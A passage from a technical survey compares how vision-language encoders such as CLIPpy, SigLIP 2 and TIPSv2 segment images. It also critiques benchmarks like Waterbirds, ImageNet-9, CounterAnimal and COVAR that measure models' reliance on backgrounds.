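Ranasinghe and colleagues trained versions of CLIPpy that differed only in pooling, all on CC-12M and starting from the same pretrained weights. Region overlap in this table measures bottom-up grouping by comparing clusters of patch tokens with the true regions, ignoring class names.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mIoU | VOC region overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
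| Maximum | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.5% |
| Average | 44.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
| Class token | 46.0% | 4.0% | 40.4% |

Maximum pooling has a very large effect on mIoU and a much smaller one on region overlap. The class-token model still separates regions fairly well, but its patch tokens don't match the right words, probably because its loss compares only the class token with captions. Maximum pooling therefore seems to work mainly by connecting patches to language. Before any training on captions, DINO already has a region overlap of 45.9%, close to CLIPpy's 47.5%.

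Maximum pooling lowers ImageNet accuracy by 3.7 points in this comparison. The actual drop may be smaller, since CLIPpy reaches 45.3% in the same paper's main results.

The starting weights also matter. All the models in the next table use maximum pooling.

| Image encoder starts from | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mIoU | VOC mIoU with a random text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 42.3% | 50.8% | 44.3% |
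| Supervised training on ImageNet | 53.3% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Random weights | 28.9% | 32.9% | 23.5% |

The first two columns of results are for models that start from Sentence-T5. Supervised training gives the best recognition but the worst segmentation, worse even than random weights. Its ImageNet accuracy is inflated because the encoder was already trained on ImageNet's labels. Ranasinghe and colleagues expected the poor segmentation, because training on labels optimizes a network to tell whole images apart, while DINO keeps more of the differences within an image.

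But DINO's features alone are not enough. When the image encoder stayed frozen at DINO's weights, mIoU with maximum pooling was only 10.4%. Token sub-sampling raised the VOC score only slightly, from 50.9% to 51.8%.

CLIPpy's advantage over GroupViT also depends on pretraining. When trained on CC-12M from random weights, including both of CLIPpy's encoders, GroupViT scored 41.1% on VOC and CLIPpy scored 23.5%. Pretraining did not help GroupViT: a version that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained from pretrained weights scored 40.1%. The comparison is inexact because GroupViT is a smaller network with an additional loss, but it suggests that maximum pooling on its own groups regions less well than GroupViT's merging step and benefits more from good starting features.

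Ranasinghe and colleagues report that CLIPpy works best on pictures with one or a few prominent objects, and that in cluttered scenes it finds objects that aren't there, misses small ones and draws boundaries badly. Like CLIP, it sometimes gives every location the name of the most prominent object. Its mIoU of 13.1% on ADE20K, a set of complex scenes with 150 classes, reflects these problems. Maximum pooling gave only marginal gains with a convolutional network, so the method may not work as well with other architectures.

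### Newer encoders with losses on patches

Since 2024, several large encoders have combined contrastive training with losses that apply to parts of an image. For example, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds two such losses for the last 20% of training. The first, which is similar to DINO's, trains a student network to match a teacher network's representation of the whole image from a crop. The second trains the student, with half of its image patches hidden, to predict the teacher's features at the hidden locations.

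A common way to test patch tokens is to train a *linear probe*, a single linear layer, on segmentation labels while the encoder stays frozen. On ADE20K, the probe reached 37.6% mIoU with the original SigLIP and 41.8% with SigLIP 2 at the same model size and resolution. SigLIP 2 also trains with a decoder that writes captions and locates objects, so the two patch losses may not account for the whole gain.

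These losses could also teach a model to rely on context. If the crop shows only water, the student can lower its loss by guessing what kind of bird is in the rest of the picture. If the hidden patches cover the bird, the student has to predict the features of those patches from the surroundings. When waterbirds usually appear over water, both tasks reward learning that correlation. Tschannen and colleagues did not design the losses to teach reliance on context, and the segmentation results cannot show whether models learn it.

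An encoder can learn good patch features that still match words poorly. *TIPS* (2024) introduced an encoder with a similar mix of losses, trained on web captions and machine-written ones. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest TIPS model had a zero-shot mIoU of only 2.6% on ADE20K, while a smaller one trained to copy its outputs scored 20.8%.

Cao and colleagues traced the difference to the visible patches. The large model's patch loss applied only to hidden patches, so the tokens of visible patches could take any form that helped fill in the hidden ones. The smaller model saw the whole image and had to match its teacher at every patch. In a test with a teacher and student of equal size, the student scored 5.9% when 75% of its patches were hidden and 20.0% when none were.

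TIPSv2 still hides some patches but applies the loss to all patches, both visible and hidden. In a controlled comparison, this change raised zero-shot mIoU on ADE20K from 3.5% to 17.6%. Linear probe performance on VOC hardly changed (from 82.8% to 82.5%), so the patch tokens already contained the information needed to separate the classes. As with maximum pooling in CLIPpy, the change mainly improved the match between patches and words.

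Other encoders get their sense of regions from a different model. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a contrastively trained encoder with 50 layers. Attention stays local up to layer 32. From layer 33 on, every patch attends to a few background patches that collect information about the whole image, and the last layer's features lose much of their spatial detail. To make a spatial variant, the developers fine-tuned the encoder so that its last layer matched two targets:

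- The features of its own layer 41 preserve information about what each region shows.
- Masks from SAM 2.1, a segmentation model, indicate which patches belong together. The developers query SAM at 1,024 points and train the encoder so that the similarities between its patches match those between the resulting mask values.

With both targets, the mIoU on ADE20K of a linear probe on the last layer rose from 38.6% to 48.9%. With the SAM masks alone, it fell, because patches from the same object became alike but objects of the same kind no longer were. Unlike GroupViT and CLIPpy, this variant depends on a model trained on masks.

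A third approach starts with an image encoder that already has good patch features and trains a text encoder to match it. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) froze DINOv2 and added two trainable layers on top. Their image embedding concatenates the class token with the average of the patch tokens, so the contrastive loss depends on every patch. They found that average pooling worked best for the patches, so maximum pooling is not necessary for matching patches to words, at least when the patch features are strong and mostly frozen. CLIPpy's poor result with average pooling may be specific to training the whole encoder from DINO's weights.

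*DINOv3* (2025) applies the same method to a stronger encoder. During long training runs, patches of the same object became less consistent. The developers added a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the model. This raised the linear probe's mIoU on ADE20K from 50.3% to as much as 55.7%.

### Zero-shot segmentation scores in 2026

Scores on ADE20K have nearly doubled since CLIPpy. The table takes CLIPpy's scores from Ranasinghe and colleagues and the newer encoders' scores from Cao and colleagues. Some models process the image in overlapping windows, which takes more computation and usually raises the score.

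| Model | mIoU, whole image at once | mIoU, overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPpy (12 million pairs) | 13.1% | |
| SigLIP 2 | 15.6% | |
| TIPS | 20.8% | |
| DINOv2 with text | | 20.6% |
| DINOv3 with text | | 24.7% |
| TIPSv2 | 24.7% | 25.1% |

The newer encoders are larger than CLIPpy and learned from more images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of their losses.

Scores on VOC are harder to compare over time. TIPSv2 scores 44.4%, below CLIPpy's 50.8% and GroupViT's 52.3%, but the models treat the background class differently. GroupViT labels a segment as background if no object class reaches a fixed threshold, which Xu and colleagues set separately for each dataset. CLIPpy represents "background" as the average embedding of dozens of terms, such as "grass", "sky" and "water". For TIPSv2, Cao and colleagues just compare each patch with the class names.

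Another line of work improves the maps from existing encoders without further training. These papers usually report an average over eight benchmarks, including VOC and PASCAL Context, each with and without the background class (listed in *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, 2026). *OV-Stitcher* (Moon, Oh and Ro, 2026) raised the best average from 48.7% to 50.7% by letting an image's windows exchange information in the last layer. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) reports 44.0% without tuning settings to each dataset, so part of the progress may come from tuning. *TraceCLIP* (2026) measures what each patch contributes to CLIP's class token, instead of using the patch's own token, and reports gains of 1.3 to 4.5 points over earlier training-free methods.

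Naming regions is still harder than separating them. A linear probe trained on ADE20K's labels reaches 54.9%, more than twice the zero-shot score of 24.7% with a DINOv3 encoder of the same size.

None of these scores measures robustness to a change of background. Benchmark photographs mostly show objects in their usual surroundings. If the surrounding water helps a model label a patch of a boat correctly, its mIoU goes up. mIoU also doesn't test the pooled embedding, which determines the label of a whole image. A model with a higher mIoU therefore separates and names regions better, but it may rely on the background as much as before.

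## Composite test sets that pair objects with the wrong background

Photographs of landbirds over open water are rare, so researchers usually make them. They cut objects out of photographs, or generate them, and place some in matching scenes and others in mismatched ones. If a model is less accurate on the mismatched scenes, the background has affected its answers. The table lists the main test sets of this kind.

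| Test set | Images | Classes | Size | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird cut-outs on photographed scenes | 2 | 5,794 test images | Worst-group accuracy |
| ImageNet-9 | Object cut-outs on other images' backgrounds | 9 | 4,050 test images per version | Accuracy gap between two versions |
| UrbanCars | Cut-outs of a car and a second object on a scene | 2 | 1,000 test images | Accuracy gaps, worst-group accuracy |
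| Spawrious | Generated dogs in generated scenes | 4 | 152,064 images in all | Test accuracy |
| ImageNet-D | Generated objects in odd places | 113 | 3,764 test images | Accuracy |
| ImageNet-OOC1k | Object cut-outs on scenes with the original object removed | 918 | 14 million possible pairs | Fall in accuracy as the mismatch grows |

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with an outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses and gulls) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then pasted each bird onto a photograph of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

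The test set breaks the correlation, with 2,255 landbirds on each kind of background and 642 waterbirds on each. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, however, they weight the four groups by their shares of the training set, where usual backgrounds dominate. The choice of weights can change the average considerably. Model A in the earlier invented example scored about 92% when usual backgrounds dominated, but would score only 81.5% if all four groups counted equally.

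### ImageNet-9 and the cost of pasting

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the effect of the background from the effect of pasting. Their set, ImageNet-9, merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They cut out the objects with an algorithm called GrabCut and made several versions of each test image:

- **Mixed-Same** puts the object on a background from another image of its own class.
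- **Mixed-Rand** uses a background from a randomly chosen class.
- **Mixed-Next** uses a background from the next class in a fixed order, so the background always clashes.

Their main measure, the background gap, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the accuracy lost to pasting should largely cancel out.

One network trained on ImageNet labelled 96.2% of the original images correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but 13.9 of those points were lost even when the background came from the right class, so with this control the background gap is only 6.0 points. In all five ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues list, the drop from the originals to Mixed-Same was larger than the background gap, which ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points.

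The result also depends on which backgrounds the researchers choose. Mixed-Rand measures the effect of a typical background. When Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background, 87.5% of the objects had at least one that made a network predict the background's class.

### UrbanCars and a second misleading cue

Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image combines an urban or country car with an urban or rural background and a second, smaller object that is also urban or rural, such as a fire hydrant or a cow (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, 2025). The eight resulting groups have 125 test images each, so one image changes a group's accuracy by 0.8 points.

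*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a network given ordinary training on this set is 98.5% accurate on images with the same mix of groups as the training data. Its accuracy is 8.3 points lower when only the background clashes with the car, 10.1 points lower when only the second object clashes, and 61.4 points lower when both do.

The combined drop is more than three times the sum of the separate drops, but this can happen without the two cues interacting inside the network. Suppose the car contributes 1.0 to the score for the right class, and each clashing cue subtracts 0.7. One clashing cue leaves a score of 0.3, which still gives the right answer, while two leave −0.4. A test with a single misleading cue can therefore overstate a model's robustness.

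The second object is also harder for grouping to handle than the background. A cow has a clear outline, so a model that separates regions well will give it its own region. The model then has to select the car's region over the cow's, even though both are foreground objects.

### Spawrious, ImageNet-D and generated images

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) avoided pasting in *Spawrious* by generating whole images. They used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to make pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). A second model wrote a caption for each picture, and they discarded pictures whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

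Spawrious contains six tasks. In the three one-to-one tasks, most training images of a breed share one background. In the hardest of these, bulldogs are mostly in the jungle and dachshunds mostly on mountains during training, but every test bulldog is on a mountain. A classifier that relied only on the background would get every test image wrong. In the three many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds, the other two share another pair, and the two groups swap backgrounds at test time. A ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) with ordinary training scored 47.0% on the hardest many-to-many task, where guessing would score 25%.

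Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well an ordinary classifier did, and they offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. The image generator could also make some combinations harder, for instance if it draws corgis less distinctly in snow than in the desert.

Spawrious is better suited to testing trained classifiers than zero-shot models. Its training images link bulldogs to the jungle, but web photographs probably do not, so CLIP is unlikely to associate the two without training on the set. The 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training images likewise has no effect on a zero-shot model, which never sees them. Only links learned from its own web data can mislead the model, and the strength of those links is unknown.

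ImageNet-D also consists of generated images. Its background subset shows objects from 113 classes in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Rubinstein and colleagues report that CLIP's ViT-L/14 model labels only 17.6% of these images correctly. However, the set includes only images that several existing models had misclassified. It also has no matching version with the same objects in ordinary places, so the low score combines the effect of the background with the difficulty of the generated objects and the selection of hard cases.

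### Measuring degrees of mismatch

All these sets treat a background as either right or wrong. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) varies the degree of mismatch. Its test set, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 1,137 backgrounds, each made by removing the object from a photograph and filling the hole with an image-completion model. Any of 12,321 objects can be pasted onto each background.

To measure how badly an object fits, they compare its class with the class of the object that was originally there. In an ImageNet classifier, the final layer holds one weight vector $u_i$ for each class $i$. The distance between two classes is

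$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

which they standardise and average over ten classifiers. One bird pasted into another bird's scene usually has a small distance, and a television pasted there has a large one.

Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairs in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP. The drop remained after they controlled for the object's position and size and for the particular object and background. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, it also remained after they controlled for sharp edges around the cut-out. Distances derived from models trained without labels, such as DINO, showed the same drop. Distances based on CLIP's text embeddings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave quite different curves, so the result depends on measuring distance visually. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human activity, accuracy rose with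 distance instead.

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside an ImageNet-trained vision transformer. In some errors, many patch tokens indicated the right class but the class token did not. The class token had moved towards the right class until the second-to-last layer, then away from it. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was still among the model's top five answers. Better pooling might correct such errors. But most of the accuracy lost at larger distances came from images in which few patch tokens indicated the right class, and choosing among the final patch tokens would not help with those images.

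### Changing parts of real photographs

Another approach corrupts part of the original photograph. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers which image regions activated particular features of a trained network. The workers judged whether each feature belonged to the object (*core*) or to something else (*spurious*). Singla and Feizi then used the activation maps as approximate masks for many more images. Adding noise to the core or spurious regions shows how much a model's accuracy depends on each.

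*Hard ImageNet* (2022), by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, covers 15 classes with especially strong spurious cues, such as skis, hockey pucks and seat belts, and provides outlines of the objects. If a model still answers "ski" after the skis are removed from the image, it must be using the snow, the skier or some other cue.

Tests that cover part of a natural scene with noise or a blank patch need no cut-outs. But noise and blank patches are unnatural too, and a blank patch in the shape of a ski still reveals the ski's outline. Removing evidence also differs from replacing it with misleading evidence. For example, a model may recognise a landbird when noise hides the forest, yet call it a waterbird when a lake is behind it.

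### Why scores from different papers don't combine

Published zero-shot results on Waterbirds vary widely, even though the test images are the same:

| Model | Class descriptions | Worst-group accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | CUB species names, grouped into two classes | 83.6% | Rubinstein and colleagues |
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | CUB species names, grouped into two classes | 72.9% | Rubinstein and colleagues |
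| CLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION) | "landbird" and "waterbird" | 51.3% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | "landbird" and "waterbird" | 50.9% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-W (LAION) | "landbird" and "waterbird" | 47.2% | Zaazou and Thomas |

The 32.3-point gap between the first and third rows is far too large to be due to chance. Even in the smallest groups, with 642 images, sampling error is only about 4 points either way. But the two models differ in size and training data, and the researchers used different procedures.

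Rubinstein and colleagues compared each image with the names of the bird species in CUB. If the best match was a species of gull, for example, the answer counted as "waterbird". Zaazou and Thomas used only the two class names, each averaged over 40 sentence templates. The words "landbird" and "waterbird" contain "land" and "water", so their embeddings may lie closer to the matching scenery than those of species names do. Species names also let the model use the associations it has learned between a bird's appearance and its name, without having to have learned which species live near water.

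Model quality may not fully explain the scores in the table. OpenAI's ResNet-50 scores 21.6 points higher than the LAION-trained ViT-B/16, although it is weaker on ImageNet. The difference must come from the class names or the training data, and only testing the same model with both sets of names could show which.

The wording of the class descriptions can change worst-group accuracy even if the image encoder stays the same. Suppose a model scores each image by subtracting its similarity to the waterbird description from its similarity to the landbird description, and answers "landbird" if the score is positive. Landbirds average +1.5 and waterbirds −1.5, a land background adds 0.5, and a water background subtracts 0.5. Individual scores vary around the resulting averages with a standard deviation of 1. A second pair of descriptions favours "waterbird" more, lowering every image's score by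 0.75.

| Descriptions | Landbird on land | Landbird over water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 98% | 84% | 98% | 84% |
| Favouring "waterbird" | 89% | 60% | over 99% | 96% |

Worst-group accuracy falls from 84% to 60%, even though the background shifts the scores by exactly the same amount as before. The domain gap also doubles for landbirds and shrinks for waterbirds. A comparison between CLIP and a model trained to group regions therefore needs the same class descriptions for both, preferably several sets.

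Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one test set often do poorly on another. They concluded that some sets do not meaningfully measure a method's performance, and they advise choosing the set that most resembles the problem at hand.

### Weaknesses of Waterbirds and similar sets

Waterbirds measures how well a model recognises birds as well as how much it relies on backgrounds. Its waterbirds include auklets, jaegers and fulmars, which many people could not name. If a model can't distinguish a jaeger from a crow, its score for the bird will be close to zero and even a weak background cue will determine its answer. A larger model may improve on Waterbirds only because it recognises more birds, while giving the water as much weight as before.

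Some of the labels are also wrong. In Waterbirds, the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee are labeled as waterbirds, apparently because a search of the species names for "tern" also found "eastern" and "western". These three land species make up roughly 90 of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set, or 7%. A zero-shot model that sorted every bird correctly into "landbird" or "waterbird" would therefore score only about 93% in the waterbird groups. The errors matter less for a classifier trained on the dataset, which can learn the wrong labels, and a procedure that uses species names avoids the problem if it groups the names to match the labels.

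Several of these test sets leave little room for improvement. Lynch and colleagues note that a method trained with group labels reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds. They also criticise the set for having only two classes, since a model can often be right by chance. CLIP's ViT-L/14 model scores 91.9% on Mixed-Rand without any correction, and some methods reach 100% on UrbanCars. When scores are this high, differences between good methods may reflect a few odd images or wrong labels.

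### Cause and frequency

Composite sets are useful because the researcher, not the photographer, chooses the background. ImageNet-9 places the same cut-out in front of different scenes, so any difference in accuracy must come from the scene. Waterbirds uses different birds on its two backgrounds, but the background each bird gets does not depend on where it was photographed. Either design can show that backgrounds cause errors.

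However, the cause may be how the object looks against the background rather than the meaning of the scene. A white gull, for example, stands out against a dark forest but may be hard to see against bright water. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that, even with their other controls, they cannot fully separate this visual effect from the effect of a mismatch in meaning.

These sets also don't measure how often objects appear on unusual backgrounds in ordinary photographs. If accuracy is 30 points lower on unusual backgrounds, and 5% of the photographs in some application have one, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. If only 0.5% have one, it falls by 0.15 points. The Waterbirds test set fixes the share at 50%, and ImageNet-D fixes it at 100%. Estimating the real share, and the accuracy loss in real scenes, requires natural photographs such as those in CounterAnimal and COVAR. In those photographs,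 however, the researcher doesn't control what else changes with the background.

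## Natural photographs in unusual settings and what the accuracy gap measures

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP on unedited photographs of animals. Their test set, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animal classes, each photographed against two kinds of background. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow, for example, but only 70.9% of those on grass. Later researchers have disputed how much of such a gap comes from the background. (The theorem on strong backgrounds discussed earlier is from the same paper.)

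### How CounterAnimal was built

Wang and colleagues downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per class from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They discarded mislabelled and damaged photographs, and any in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the picture. They sorted the backgrounds into 14 types, such as water, snow and grass, and tested a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on the LAION-400M collection of web images) on the photographs. They kept only the classes where the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each of these classes, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background into the "hard" group. This gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

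*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, an earlier version of the paper, called the groups "common" and "counter". "Easy" and "hard" are more accurate names, because the split depends on accuracy and not on how often each background occurs. To check that hard backgrounds were also rare, Wang and colleagues looked at the 100 images in a larger web collection that best matched each animal's name. Polar bears were on snow in 17 of their 100 images and on grass in one. But for seven of the 44 animals listed, the hard background was more common. Arctic foxes, for instance, were on grass in 26 images and on snow in 23.

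Choosing backgrounds by accuracy also exaggerates the gap. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of two backgrounds, with 100 photographs of each, the measured accuracies will differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time by chance. The model used for the selection does have an unusually large gap of 30.2 points, which fell to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues replaced their single sentence template with the average of 80 templates.

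Chance cannot explain the whole effect, since the other CLIP models in the main comparison have gaps of 9.4 to 24.2 points. Those gaps may also be somewhat exaggerated, though, because a photograph taken at an awkward angle is hard for any of the models.

### Model size, training data and ImageNet classifiers

The table shows some of the results. Each model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

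| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Classifier ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

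Larger models have smaller accuracy gaps. Training on a carefully filtered collection such as DataComp-1B also narrows the gap, but training on five times as many web images barely narrows it.

The improvement disappears if the gap is measured as a ratio of errors. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the smallest in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors on hard backgrounds as on easy ones, and the largest makes 1.9 times as many. The ratio for the DataComp model is also 1.9. These better models make fewer errors on both kinds of background, but their errors increase by at least as large a factor as the smallest model's when the background is hard. Wang and colleagues still report that model size and data filtering help on a measure that adjusts for differences in overall accuracy.

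Classifiers trained on ImageNet labels had smaller accuracy gaps than CLIP models of the same size. The gap was 10.0 points for the ImageNet ViT-B/16 and 16.5 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. The ImageNet classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of all 45 classes. They also benefited because CounterAnimal's backgrounds were chosen based on CLIP's errors. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection using an ImageNet classifier, they got different backgrounds for many animals, and the ranking reversed. For ResNet-101, CLIP's gap rose from 19.1 points on the original set to 21.0 on the new one, while the ImageNet classifier's gap rose from 13.6 to 22.9.

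CLIP and ImageNet classifiers have therefore learned partly different background cues, so a test based on one model's errors can make the other look robust. On another set of cues, *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but did worse with ambiguous class names such as "crane" and with text in images.

Two early chat models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, had gaps of only 8.3 and 10.0 points. But they labelled 39.7% and 30.1% of the hard photographs correctly, even with only 20 classes to choose from, so their small gaps are not evidence of robustness.

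### Removing the background closes part of the gap

If the background causes the accuracy gap, removing the background should close it. Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out and placed them on plain grey before classifying them. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points when they used the correct label to help choose which region to classify, and to 8.8 points when they chose without it. They concluded that the hard photographs may be harder even without their backgrounds, by roughly 8 to 10 points.

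For some models, removing the background barely changed the gap, which stayed at around 10 points for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 points for a larger model trained on another filtered collection. The DataComp model has about the same gap with backgrounds as OpenAI's model has without them. Filtering the training data may already have removed most of the reliance on backgrounds that CounterAnimal can detect, leaving mainly the difference in difficulty.

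The 6.5 points that disappeared for OpenAI's model are only a rough estimate of the background's effect. The estimate could be too high because the method also enlarges the animal to fill the frame, which could help more with hard photographs if the animals in them are smaller. It could also be too low. If a mask cuts off part of an animal standing among branches, the photograph stays hard for a reason unrelated to the original background.

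Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that takes a mask as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. The remaining gap is weaker evidence that the photographs differ in difficulty, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels and may use them.

### Tracing errors to image regions

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which part of the photograph each wrong answer depended on. Their method uses grouping to diagnose an existing CLIP model, with no retraining:

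1. A clustering algorithm divides the image's patch tokens into groups of similar patches, for example seven groups.
2. The method blocks attention to one group's patches in every layer, so that the class token cannot collect information from them.
3. It measures how far the similarity between the image and a class description falls.

If the similarity is $s$ for the full image and $s_k$ with group $k$ blocked, the importance of that group is

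$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Colouring each group by its importance gives a heatmap. To check the heatmaps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than when they used the rankings from earlier methods, which suggests that the heatmaps mark regions that affect its predictions.

They then made a heatmap for each wrong label and compared it with a segmentation model's masks of the foreground and background. They counted an error as background-driven if the heatmap matched the background better. For the remaining errors, they asked the chat model GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a black gibbon) do. If so, they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion.

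On CounterAnimal, CLIP's ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, while fine-grained confusions made up 60.4% of all errors. The category percentages must be shares of errors, not photographs, because in some of the paper's other results they add up to more than the error rate. On that reading, background-driven errors affected 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. This 1.4-point difference is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

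Removing the background closed more than two-fifths of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The models differ in size, but the two methods also measure different things. Removing the background tests whether the answer would change without it. The heatmap shows which region contributes most to the similarity with the wrong label, and that region need not be the cause of the error. Suppose a landbird over water produces these invented similarities:

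| Description | From the bird | From the water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "landbird" | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| "waterbird" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The model wrongly answers "waterbird". Blocking the bird lowers the similarity to "waterbird" by 0.15, and blocking the water lowers it by 0.10. The bird therefore gets 60% of the importance, and the error will probably count as foreground-driven. But without the water, the model would have answered "landbird", with a similarity of 0.17 against 0.15 for "waterbird".

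The background is most likely to decide the answer this way when two species look alike, so some of the fine-grained confusions may also depend on it. The masks may hide other errors caused by the background. Agarwal and colleagues asked the segmentation model for all "foreground objects", so an error caused by a bucket beside the animal counts as foreground-driven, even though the bucket is part of the context.

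Removing the background is therefore the better test of what causes the gap. More than half of the gap remains for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 when the background is removed, which supports Agarwal and colleagues' view that accuracy on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of reliance on the background.

### Editing the background of real photographs

Agarwal and colleagues built a second test set, COVAR, to vary the background separately from the object. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture, then used the image-editing model Emu2 to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a crowded market.

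On the resulting 33,000 images, CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that feed in streams).

Background-driven errors seem too rare to explain such a large loss. They made up 15.6% of the errors on these images, and the model mislabelled 47.8% of the images, so they affected about 7.5% of all the images. Even if the original photographs had produced no such errors, this would explain less than a third of the loss. The heatmaps may have missed some cases in which the background decided the answer, as in the landbird example. The editing may also have changed the objects.

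Agarwal and colleagues told Emu2 to edit only the background, and they state that the object stayed the same. The instruction does not guarantee this, because a generative editor can also redraw the animal. A redrawn lizard with slightly different scales may look like another species, and the resulting error would count as a fine-grained confusion. In another part of COVAR, where they extended the scene around an object, they used a mask to restrict the changes to the surroundings.

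COVAR's main comparison is also between edited and unedited images, so the accuracy loss includes any loss caused by the editing itself. ImageNet-9 uses its Mixed-Same images to control for the effect of pasting. A similar control for COVAR would place each object in a new scene of its usual kind. Some classes lose almost no accuracy, so editing does not ruin every image, but it could still damage a slug's texture more than a warplane's outline.

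### Results for 18 models on COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models on the edited images. The table shows seven of them. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were driven by the background.

| Model | Accuracy | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
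| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B, 378 pixels) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (256 pixels) | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 (384 pixels) | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 (256 pixels) | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |

Accuracy varies much more across models than the share of images with background-driven errors, which is between about 5% and 10% for every model except the last. The more accurate models mainly make fewer errors of other kinds.

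Of the two SigLIP models with 16-pixel patches, only SigLIP 2 was trained with losses on patches, so comparing them gives some indication of whether grouping helps. SigLIP 2 is 6.6 points more accurate here, but both models make background-driven errors on the same share of images. The models also differ in resolution and other training details, so this is only weak evidence that the patch losses do not reduce reliance on the background.

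Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce this reliance. In the table, this holds for SigLIP 2 but not for OpenAI's models, whose share of errors is slightly higher with 16-pixel patches than with 32-pixel ones.

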